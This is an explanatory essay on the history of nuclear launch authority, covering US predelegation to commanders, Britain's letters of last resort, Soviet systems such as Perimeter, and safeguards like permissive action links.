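The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an "immediate and vital military threat" to the country or to major American forces. One example was a submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. Lay pointed out that a single submarine would therefore count as a major assault. Another clause let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked what would happen if American forces were fighting in the Middle East and the attacker came from a country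 there. He also doubted that the phrase "within effective enemy striking range of the United States" meant anything once missiles could cross oceans.

The approved version kept examples but tied them more closely to scale. According to the National Security Archive (2001), commanders could not respond to "minor" incidents. They could respond only if Soviet or Chinese forces attacked "major" American forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". A commander under fire therefore had to make two difficult judgments, about the size of the attack and the enemy's intent.

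The definition did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas, except for a reference to missiles. In Burr's example, if Soviet-allied armies had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the European commander could have used them first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it matched NATO planning at the time, which relied on early nuclear use in a large European war.

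### Confirming the attack and losing contact

The instructions to SAC allowed retaliation only if a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred", as authenticated by procedures that the president had approved. The published pages don't include those procedures, but they do include the assumption that the president would have about the same information about an attack as the Defense Department. The military therefore needed advance authority only in case Eisenhower was dead or out of contact, not because it would know more than he did.

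Under the retaliation clause, the decision to retaliate remained the president's unless immediate communication between him and responsible defence officials had become impossible. A further clause covered a commander who could not reach the Joint Chiefs, but censors removed the rest of that sentence, which would have set out what he could do.

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* gives more detail on what a commander was to do when communications failed. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after he had followed set procedures and established that communication was impossible. A later paragraph on retaliation refers back to an authentication procedure in the same part of the document. That procedure seems to be the passage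 on failed communications, though cuts in the text make it hard to be certain. If so, the commander could treat the failure to reach anyone as confirmation of an attack.

### What a commander could do

Lay found the boundary between defence and retaliation unclear. One paragraph of the 1958 draft allowed the use of nuclear weapons against "all elements of the attacking forces", including those inside the Soviet bloc. He noted that this fitted the definition of defence but could amount to retaliation when long-range weapons were used. A commander defending a fleet might decide that the attacking force included the airfields it had come from.

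The 1958 draft weakened the requirement for allied consent. The 1957 authorisation had made one type of use "subject to the consent of the country sovereign over the territory involved". The 1958 draft replaced this with "applicable agreements or understandings, if any". Lay flagged the change as significant, because a commander would now need consent only where an existing agreement required it. Eisenhower had also told the State Department to look for agreements that hindered American forces from defending themselves, and to revise them where it thought fit.

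A list that officials drew up in 1961, summarised by Burr (2020) in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, shows how much "if any" mattered. The United States needed the prime minister's agreement to use British bases, and would consult him about nuclear use anywhere else if time permitted. Japan had to give permission before any combat operation from its soil. But the United States recognised "no limitations" on using nuclear weapons in South Korea, Okinawa or West Germany, where the war was most likely to start.

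The Atlantic instructions also contained a recall clause. A commander retaliating after a nuclear attack had to warn his bomber crews that he might call them back before they reached their targets. This was the only part of the text that made a release decision partly reversible, and it was consistent with the rule that the authority lapsed once somebody reached the president. Missiles could not be recalled, and recalling bombers required working radio contact with them in a war that had already cut the commander off from Washington.

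### Onward delegation in the Pacific

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, toured Pacific command posts in 1959 and 1960 for a Navy-sponsored study of nuclear control. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he recalls learning that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had delegated his own authority to subordinates on similar terms, allowing them to act if they lost contact with him. The links between Washington and Hawaii, and between Hawaii and the western Pacific, each failed about once a day on average.

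The documents support part of this. Lay quotes the 1957 authorisation as allowing authority to go down to, "but not below", the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, so Felt could have pointed to written support for delegating to the head of the Seventh Fleet. But Eisenhower may not have wanted him to. At a meeting in December 1958, the record of which the National Security Archive has also published, Eisenhower insisted that nobody should pass the authority on to lower-level commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. Because the Seventh Army was a numbered army, the authorisation he had signed seemed to permit what he objected to, or at least left open who had to approve it. It stated that the authority "will be extended where necessary and appropriate", but did not name anyone who could extend it.

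Ellsberg's other claims are harder to check. The figure of one outage a day rests on his account alone. A 1977 newspaper story, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (Papers Past), quotes him on a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who "felt he could order these planes into action". A major was far below the level that the authorisation allowed. The story is evidence only of what one officer believed. That belief is still worrying, because an officer's mistaken belief that he has the authority is the "misinformation" that Eisenhower's instructions were supposed to prevent.

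The reliability of a trigger based on lost contact depends on how often the line fails in peacetime. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and that an attack would certainly cut the line. If the line otherwise fails on one day a year, then on a day when it is dead there is about a 3.5% chance that an attack has happened. If it fails every day, the chance is still 1 in 10,000, so the commander learns nothing from the outage.

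The Atlantic instructions guarded against this by requiring a commander to try every other route before drawing any conclusion. If Felt's subordinates had the same rule, one failed cable would not have been enough for them to draw one. Ellsberg worried most about an outage during a confrontation such as the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, when officers would already have been expecting an attack and might not have tried every route.

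### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster showed him a book of "existing advance authorizations" from the president's emergency briefcase. Kennedy left them in place. According to Burr, Kennedy did not want to go against a major military decision by the man who had commanded the D-Day landings.

President Lyndon Johnson approved a simplified version in March 1964, on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. Notes of his briefing, described in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012), show authority passing from the president to the vice-president and then to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara. The country had no vice-president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law, but nobody at the meeting seems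 to have planned to contact him.

Later that year predelegation became an election issue. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, spoke about it in public. Johnson denied that any such authority existed and never corrected the record. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, and the next day wrote Johnson a one-page summary of what the instructions allowed. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) describes four emergencies.

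| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or from space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
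| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | Nuclear weapons against the hostile forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy traced the difference in contact rules to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. That is a sensible basis for a threshold, since a mistaken explosion high over the ocean would do far less harm than a mistaken attack on Moscow. The exception in the last row is more troubling because it let a commander who was losing a battle decide whether he could spare the time to call.

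### The Furtherance revision

By 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford asked Johnson to change them. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting with the President* (1968), they required "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing.

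Clifford recommended three changes. Commanders could respond on a limited scale and only against the country responsible, since the attack might be small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive a second document summarizing American agreements with foreign governments, which explained what the clause on allied consent meant in practice. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

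The Joint Chiefs had estimated in 1961 that an attack by the full American force would kill about 104 million people in China. Under the old orders, those people might have died because of a Soviet attack or accident in which China had no part. The main US war plan had allowed a president to spare individual countries since its 1963 edition. Burr infers that the 1964 instructions gave no such option to a commander acting for a dead president.

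Johnson may not have known this. Bundy's summary described retaliation against the Soviet Union but did not mention China. Either the orders were expanded to include China between 1964 and 1968, or Johnson had relied on an incomplete summary. Burr could not tell which, because the 1964 instructions were still heavily censored in 2012.

The revised instructions also let the commanders for the Pacific, Europe, SAC and continental air defence pass on their "personal authority" if they became unavailable. Eisenhower had wanted to approve such onward delegation case by case, but written rules now covered it. Most of the details are still secret, including what Johnson's advisers meant by a "limited response".

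### Was predelegation worth the risk?

The main argument for predelegation was that retaliation should not depend on one person's survival, and Eisenhower, who had a heart attack and a stroke in office, had personal reasons to take it seriously. But a threat deters only an enemy who knows or suspects that it exists, and the government kept its arrangements secret, except those for air defence. Johnson even denied them. The secrecy weakened the best reason for predelegation, but it made sense politically, since Dulles thought allies might rebel and the government valued the public image of presidential control.

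Limited defensive use has a different justification, which does not depend on what the enemy knows. Bombers could cross the coast before officers reached the president. The weakness of this arrangement was the number of people and weapons involved. Bright suggests that air-defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because they were widely deployed and officers could fire them in a crisis without asking permission.

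Defenders can also point out that written instructions restrain commanders as well as empowering them. The Archive argues that presidents approved the instructions partly to avoid a general nuclear war. A commander whose forces were collapsing in Germany had an explicit order not to strike the Soviet Union, which was better than leaving him to improvise. But this restraint needed Soviet cooperation, and Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war. America's own war plan from 1960 onwards also called for massive use of nuclear weapons at the start.

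The political scientist Peter Roman, who called the system "Ike's Hair Trigger", asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up so much control and accepted the added danger. Eisenhower would probably have answered that he was not giving up control, because the delegated authority ended as soon as anyone could reach him. That answer works for retaliation after a confirmed nuclear attack, where the whole problem is that the president cannot be reached. It is much less convincing for a conventional attack on troops overseas. The United States would then have been the first to use nuclear weapons, perhaps on the orders of a general who had lost a telephone line, and the president could not have undone it after regaining contact. Johnson's advisers were right to remove the authority for that case first.

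### Sole authority today

American presidents are usually said to hold sole authority over nuclear weapons, meaning that only the president can order their use and nobody else has to agree. Military aides carrying the "football", the modern version of Eisenhower's emergency briefcase, routinely accompany both the president and the vice-president. Burr (2025) recalls that an officer was carrying one behind Vice President Mike Pence as he escaped the crowd that broke into the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Who holds this authority after the president is a legal question. Hayes (2026) describes a 2017 email in which US Strategic Command, which now runs American nuclear forces, based nuclear authority on the statutes about who may exercise the president's powers.

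The president may have very little time to decide whether to launch. In a minute-by-minute outline of the decision by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), the head of Strategic Command briefs the president between the ninth and tenth minutes on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and makes a recommendation.

A president with sole authority can still predelegate the use of nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower did. It is uncertain whether any president since Johnson has kept such an arrangement. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, said that President Bill Clinton rolled it back around 1993. In 1998, however, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*) that some elements still existed, and the White House declined to comment. Both accounts could be true if Clinton cut the system down without abolishing it.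 Burr wrote in 2012 that plans to keep a successor alive and in contact might have replaced predelegation, but that the public record did not show whether they had.

The censorship of the 1959 instructions is another clue. When they came up for release in 2001, the Defense Department's representative apparently objected to publishing them in full because some of the text related to war plans still in effect. The objection may have concerned targets or procedures rather than who could give the order.

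## Acting when the leader has gone silent

Eisenhower's commanders could use nuclear weapons after losing contact with the president, but only once they had tried every other line of communication. The crew of a British missile submarine has fewer options because it listens without transmitting, to avoid giving away its position. If the broadcasts stop, the crew cannot ask why. Since around 1970, British prime ministers have therefore left each submarine commander a sealed letter with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed.

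### Who writes the letters of last resort

David Cameron told Parliament in November 2015 that writing the letters was one of a new prime minister's first actions, and refused to say more (Parallel Parliament, *Trident Missiles*, 2015). Before Keir Starmer wrote his in July 2024, The Independent reported that the country's top civil servant and the head of the armed forces would brief him on the damage a Trident missile can do, then leave him alone with paper and envelopes. He had to write four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. The task of writing them passed to Andy Burnham in July 2026.

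A letter can outlast its writer's time in office. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) recounts that Tony Blair was annoyed in 1997 to learn that a submarine carrying John Major's letter had sailed shortly before Blair took office. For the rest of that patrol, its commander might have followed Major's wishes even though voters had just removed him. It may be possible to replace a letter during a patrol. In *Information regarding how the handwritten sealed letters by the new Prime Minister* (2019), the Ministry of Defence told a member of the public that it held information on how new letters reach a submarine on patrol, but withheld it on security grounds.

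The letters are the last of several precautions. The best evidence for the others is a secret brief that officials prepared in 1983 for the winner of that year's general election, quoted at length in Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024). As tension rose, the prime minister would appoint two ministers as nuclear deputies. One would wait in Whitehall and the other at the fleet's headquarters in Northwood, on the edge of London. Ministers and officials could also scatter around the country in groups, with each group ready to become a new central government. In February 1984, an MP asked Margaret Thatcher who could authorise firing if she were incapacitated. She replied that disclosing this would not be in the interests of national security (Hansard, 1984).

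The 1983 brief also describes a British form of predelegation. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command could order retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach any political authority. The head of the fleet had no such power. The government saw no need for it because submarines could wait, whereas bombers could escape destruction only by taking off, and then they had a few hours' fuel in which to attack.

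### When a commander may open the letter

In 1983, each British submarine carrying Polaris, the missile that preceded Trident, had two envelopes. The commander opened the first if there were indications of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. It contained instructions from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet on when the commander could open the second, which contained the prime minister's orders. Four hours of silence alone therefore did not release those orders. The published part of the brief does not include the conditions for opening the second envelope.

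Thin Pinstriped Line describes the two envelopes as current practice, but its evidence is the Polaris file. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, discusses the Trident submarines in *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). He writes that a commander must complete a "most complex and exhaustive process", which has many stages and takes considerable time. He does not list the stages because he kept to what was already public.

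The most famous of these checks is whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, is still on the air. In 1996 the historian Peter Hennessy wrote that tuning in to it would be a commander's final check. *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie* (Bevins, 1996) quotes him as saying that the commander would open the orders if the programme was missing for "a highly secret number of days". Hennessy later called it one of the very last tests. He is a careful historian with good access to officials, but he did not name his source, and most later versions of the story seem to go back to him.

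Some of the embellishments are doubtful. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* repeats a report that submarines went on nuclear alert in 2004 when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. An alert after 15 minutes is hard to reconcile with a test that lasts days, or even with the four hours of 1983. The BBC closed Radio 4's long-wave service, the signal that carried furthest, in the summer of 2026. If the test was real, the navy has presumably had to change it.

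### What the letters may order

The usual list of options also comes from Hennessy, who attributed it to an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner". Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) quotes the list, in which the prime minister can tell the commander to join the Americans if they are still there, make for Australia if it is still there, attack the enemy's capital, or use his own judgement. A 2008 BBC radio documentary, *The Human Button*, gave a slightly different list. In Farley's (2008) summary, the commander can be told to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to place his submarine under American or Australian command. Hennessy's list has no explicit order to hold fire, although sailing to Australia might amount to one.

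In July 2026 the news site 20 Working Days asked the Ministry of Defence for any documents showing whether these were the options. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the ministry replied on 16 July that it had searched and held nothing. In 2019 it had admitted to holding information but refused to release it. The 2026 reply does not show that the list is wrong, because the Cabinet Office administers the letters, and the ministry suggested asking there. The four options remain a plausible report from one anonymous official, and a prime minister writing by hand could presumably order something else.

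### What silence proves

A commander who hears nothing has to judge how likely it is that Britain has been attacked. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a devastating attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that an attack would silence the naval broadcasts 90% of the time, and that faults silence them on 0.1% of other days. In 100 million days, the broadcasts would go silent on 900 of the 1,000 days with an attack and on about 100,000 days without one. The probability of an attack, given silence, is therefore 900 out of roughly 100,900, or about 0.9%. An attack is still very unlikely, even though silence has multiplied the odds of one by 900.

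Suppose the commander tries a second channel that has the same rates and fails independently of the first. It would also be silent on 810 of the 900 attack days, but on only about 100 of the 100,000 other days. The probability of an attack rises to 810 out of 910, or about 89%.

Nearly all of that jump depends on the assumption that the two channels fail independently. If a damaged aerial stops the submarine from receiving either channel, the second silence only confirms that the aerial is damaged. The next table keeps the other figures the same but assumes that some of the innocent silences have a cause that stops both channels.

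| Innocent silences with a common cause | Probability of attack when both channels are silent |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 7% |
| All | 0.8% |

Even if a common cause accounts for only one innocent silence in a hundred, it more than halves the probability that the silence is not innocent. Gower describes a system that transmits by several routes and frequencies and has no single point of failure, which should make innocent silences rarer. But a commander still gains more from one check that works differently from the others than from several more radio channels.

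Waiting also helps a commander tell an attack from a fault. If crews and engineers repair most faults within days, a long silence might be a hundred times rarer than a short one on days without an attack. A long silence on one channel would then mean a 47% chance of an attack. If a crisis raises the prior chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, even a short silence means a 47% chance. British intelligence assessments in the 1960s judged that a surprise attack in peacetime was unlikely and that the main danger was miscalculation during a period of tension, so a sensible commander would think hard about the last news he received before the silence.

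Someone could correctly infer that Britain has been attacked and still not know whether anyone is left in charge. Readers commenting on Naval Gazing's article point out that a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics over a wide area. Because Britain is compact, a limited attack might silence every long-range transmitter but leave most people alive. Every radio check would then fail at once, even though a minister might still be able to decide.

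### B-59

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 had to make this kind of inference. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that Moscow had sent towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo as well as conventional ones. On 27 October, American destroyers trapped it underwater and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the signal meant, but surviving submariners said that nobody had told them.

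Vadim Orlov, who led a signals intelligence team aboard, published the most dramatic account 40 years later. The batteries were running down, men were fainting in the heat, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow. According to Orlov, Savitsky shouted that war might already have started above them and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then talked to Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be travelling on B-59, and to the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Savitsky calmed down and surfaced.

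It is reasonable to believe that Arkhipov was a steadying influence, but the evidence does not show that he cast a deciding vote. Orlov's account describes a consultation, but not the vote in the popular version, where three officers had to agree, two voted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Some other veterans of the operation doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a different danger. After B-59 surfaced, American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns around it. He thought a captain could have mistaken this for an attack, dived and used his weapons.

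The submariners also disagreed about their authority. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, recalled an admiral telling the captains before they sailed that they could use the nuclear torpedo if an attack holed the hull or if Moscow ordered it. Others remembered needing an order from Moscow in every case. Neither version would have allowed Savitsky to fire on 27 October, because his hull was intact and no order had come. But a crew that had heard explosions for hours and believed war had begun might not have followed the rules exactly.

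Savitsky seemed to have two signs of war, silence from Moscow and explosions around the hull. The destroyers caused both by dropping charges and keeping him too deep to use his radio. The explosions were therefore much weaker confirmation that the silence meant war than they must have seemed from inside the submarine.

### Perimeter

Two decades later the Soviet Union built a system to draw the inference partly by machine. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates its entry into service to 1985. Much of the popular literature relies on a 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. The steps below combine that account, which Gizmodo also summarises,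 with other published descriptions.

1. Senior leaders switch the system on during a crisis. In normal times it cannot start a launch.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground shocks, radiation, air pressure and heat.
3. If the readings indicate an explosion, the system checks its link to the military leadership's war room. If the link is working, it waits for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, and stands down if there is no further sign of attack.
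4. If the link is dead, or goes dead during the wait, launch authority passes to a crew in a protected underground bunker.
5. The crew can launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

This design is better than a single silent channel because leaders would switch it on only when they already thought an attack was likely, and because an earthquake would shake the ground without producing radiation. But one accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the link. The crew would then have to work out whether a war had started.

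Accounts differ mainly on whether the crew has any choice. In Gizmodo's summary, a person in the bunker decides whether to launch. Other popular accounts describe a sequence that, once the system is on and detects an attack, ends with the firing of every land-based missile. Yarynich had inside knowledge of the system, so his account of a human crew is the better evidence. However, it does not settle how free a junior officer, alone in a bunker, would feel to refuse after the system had indicated that the country's leaders were dead.

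Its current status is also unclear. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported in 2009 that the system was still in place but on lower alert, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a Russian newspaper that it was on duty. Neither statement shows what the system's equipment can do now, or whether people and machines still divide the work as they did in the 1980s.

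### Should a leader leave such orders?

The 1983 brief argues that Britain's deterrent would not be "credible in all circumstances" if the country made no provision for the destruction of its government and the Russians found out. Gower adds that an enemy cannot rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, "whatever the PM has written". A prime minister can therefore order the commander to hold fire without weakening deterrence, as long as nobody finds out.

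Denis Healey seems to have relied on the same secrecy. As defence secretary in the 1960s, he was one of the ministers who would have decided on retaliation if the prime minister, Harold Wilson, had been killed. According to Knight, in *Finger on the nuclear button*, Healey said decades later that he would have refused to retaliate even as Soviet weapons were falling on Britain, "because most of the people you kill would be innocent civilians". Farley notes that Healey had to hide this during exercises to keep his job. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said he would have given the order if he had felt it necessary, but would never have forgiven himself if he had lived.

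Knight wrote in 2008 that these were the only two decision-makers who had revealed their intentions. Forces News claims that former prime ministers Major, Blair and Gordon Brown have since told the BBC that they ruled out attacks on civilian targets. Naval Gazing found no sign of such statements in 2026, and they would be surprising, since they would tell an enemy what to expect from later prime ministers.

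Healey's objection is hard to answer once the letter is open, because deterrence has already failed and killing millions of people cannot restore it. One of Naval Gazing's readers argues that a country wastes its money if it buys submarines able to survive an attack and then orders them not to fire. Another replies that the submarines have already repaid their cost if they prevented the war. The second reader is right about the money, but the first has a point about commitment, because an enemy might eventually guess if every prime minister privately reasoned like Healey. A third reader suggests that retaliation could protect British survivors from invasion, which might justify attacking the enemy's armed forces but hardly its cities.

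The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* also describes a practical objection, that a letter written in advance cannot take account of facts that would matter after an attack. The commander might not know who had attacked, whether it was an accident, or whether an ally was already negotiating a ceasefire. An order to use his own judgement leaves the decision to him without giving him this information. An order to retaliate may not bind him in practice. James Acton writes in the Arms Control Wonk article that he had heard senior naval figures suggest a commander might use his own judgement anyway.

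Perimeter's defenders make a different argument, which holds even if the enemy does not know the system exists. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's Soviet sources as saying that the system was built to restrain their own side. If retaliation is certain anyway, a leader who gets a doubtful warning of incoming missiles can wait to see whether it is false. The logic is good, but the sources are insiders who had reason to present the system favorably, and it could restrain only leaders who trusted it. It also did nothing to deter the United States while it was secret.

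British submarines offer the same benefit with less risk. A prime minister who doubts a warning can wait because the submarine will survive, and the commander can wait because nobody can find him. Another week of silence does him little harm and makes a mistake less likely, so he has strong reason to look for a surviving authority before he fires. This makes the option of joining the Americans better than it sounds, because Washington would probably know who had attacked and whether the war was still going on. But a foreign president would then decide whether to use Britain's weapons, and the planner allowed that there might be no United States left to join.

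## Codes, keys and shared consent

A British submarine commander needs the prime minister's letter for permission to fire, but he is physically able to fire without it. Authority comes from law and orders, while ability depends on who has the weapon, the codes and enough people to launch it. By Ellsberg's account, the major at Kunsan had twelve armed aircraft but no authority to send them anywhere. A president who has lost all communication with the forces has the authority to order a launch but no way to deliver the order.

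Nuclear states mostly rely on a few safeguards to stop people from using weapons without authority.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it prevents | How it can block a proper order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link (PAL), a lock on the weapon | A code that someone else holds | Use by the weapon's own crew, or by a thief | The code never arrives, or everyone who knows it is dead |
| Two-person rule | Two authorised people acting together | Use by one disturbed or mistaken person | One of the two is dead, missing or unwilling |
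| Warheads stored apart from missiles and aircraft | Time, transport and a second unit to hand over the warheads | Use by a missile or aircraft crew acting alone | An attack destroys the store or the road, or comes before assembly is complete |

Separate storage has another drawback. As Arceneaux and Feaver point out in *The Fulcrum of Fragility*, putting weapons together early in a crisis can look to an enemy like preparation for an attack.

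South Africa used several safeguards for the six bombs it built in the 1980s. The president had to send simultaneous orders to the ministers of defence and energy, who passed codes down parallel chains. Each bomb was stored as two halves in separate vaults and also had a mechanical lock.

None of these safeguards protects against a bad order from a leader with sole authority, such as the American president.

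### Locks for the weapons in Europe

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the United States had about 500 nuclear warheads in Europe for NATO forces. He stopped sending more while officials studied who controlled them, according to a Pentagon briefing published by the National Security Archive. Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements for weapons assigned to allies were legal. In the Archive's documents, officials also worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one.

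Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the options in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty:

1. stopping one deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
3. stopping American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle;
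4. making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Existing measures partly achieved the first. Nobody could fully achieve the fourth until engineers designed a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

Under the proposal, most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On some bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, without which the bomb would not work. The plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would go in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon so small that it was hard to fit with a lock.

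He also recognised that a lock's effect depends on who has the code. Commanders could keep it at any level. If they gave it to the American officer guarding the weapon, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock. Feaver made a similar point to the Senate in 2017, when he said that the rules for managing codes mattered more than the locks, and that the people involved mattered more than either.

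On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, which covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. It would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. In March 1963 the government gave the work the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). By August 1963 it had not decided whether to put locks on Minuteman, its new land-based missile, because it was waiting for a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

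The locks came too late for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, as even Wiesner's quickest option would not have locked the American missiles in Turkey and Italy before June 1963. Kennedy therefore had to rely on orders, and he asked for a new one forbidding crews to fire without his authorisation. History News Network reproduces the exchange, in which Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told him that the Joint Chiefs objected because such instructions had already been issued. Kennedy still insisted.

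Locks are also less effective once a war has started. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards mainly prevent unauthorised use before the president has released any weapons. The danger of unauthorised use grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to control what happens next.

### Why submarines were different

The US Navy's missile submarines had no comparable lock until 1997. Mel Lyman, a retired navy captain, explained why in an article for the Naval Submarine League. Elsewhere, PALs were meant to stop two people on duty, or a pilot and co-pilot, from starting a war together, which a two-person rule cannot do. Submariners argued that a launch at sea already needed so many people that a lock would be redundant. The captain and the executive officer had to announce the release order over separate systems, and the missile crew had to hear both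 announcements. A code in the order also had to match a sealed code on board that two people controlled jointly.

Another argument for leaving submarines unlocked is that if an attack killed everyone who could send the code, the crew of a locked submarine would survive but be unable to retaliate.

Since 1 October 1997 the captain's key, which is needed to launch the missiles, has been kept in a safe whose combination the crew can work out only with information from the launch message. The change followed a 1992 recommendation by a commission on nuclear safeguards led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. According to Lyman, the commission dismissed the fear of a rogue crew but valued a second check that an order was real, and it accepted slightly lower readiness because the Cold War was over.

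Separate organisations create and distribute the two codes, so a forger would have to obtain both. But both checks depend on the same incoming message, and if it never arrives the crew can complete neither check. An American captain could not carry out orders in a letter like the British one unless it came with the combination.

The navy's engineers had to leave the equipment they shared with Britain unchanged. According to Arceneaux and Feaver, British submarine missiles have no technical lock, and neither did the British air force's earlier bombs. They cite a BBC report headlined "British Nukes Were Protected by Bike Locks". They attribute the lack of locks mostly to the armed forces, which took part in nuclear planning from the start and successfully resisted PALs. Habit probably helped too, since Britain kept the arrangement after the Soviet threat had gone. The British government also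 believed that giving crews the ability to fire in peacetime made its deterrent more credible.

### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver's research on nuclear command distinguishes assertive control, in which the centre must act before anyone in the field can use a weapon, from delegative control, in which people in the field can use one unless the centre restrains them. The difference matters most when the field stops hearing from the centre. In the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, the political scientist Vipin Narang describes assertive systems as failing safe and delegative ones as failing deadly.

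No state can keep the ability to fire entirely at the centre, because somebody in the field has to launch the weapon. Narang, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), concludes that the useful question is when a state hands that ability over. Arceneaux and Feaver sort states by this timing. Delegative states hand it over in peacetime, states with what they call conditional control do so early in a crisis, and assertive states do so late in a crisis. Conditional control therefore concerns the ability to fire and differs from a conditional authorisation, which gives permission.

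They test five factors that might affect whether a state delegates. A nuclear-armed enemy that could destroy the arsenal or kill the leadership should push a state towards delegation, because it may have to use its weapons quickly or lose them. A neighbour with a stronger conventional army, a plan to use nuclear weapons first, and politically influential armed forces should also make delegation more likely. Fear of coups and revolts should make it less likely, since leaders will want to keep the weapons away from rivals.

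The results for the eight nuclear powers they studied, which exclude the United States and Russia, are mixed. China and India both face nuclear-armed rivals but have kept assertive control, so nuclear vulnerability explains less than Cold War theorists expected. A severe conventional threat is a better explanation, since Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea all faced one and all adopted delegative or conditional control. But eight countries are too few to separate the effects of five overlapping causes, particularly when much of the evidence about countries such as Israel and North Korea is guesswork.

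### Soviet tactical weapons in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union sent nuclear weapons to Cuba under two kinds of control. Its officers there apparently could not fire the long-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but they could fire the tactical weapons, which were for use against an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of all the warheads, while General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet forces on the island.

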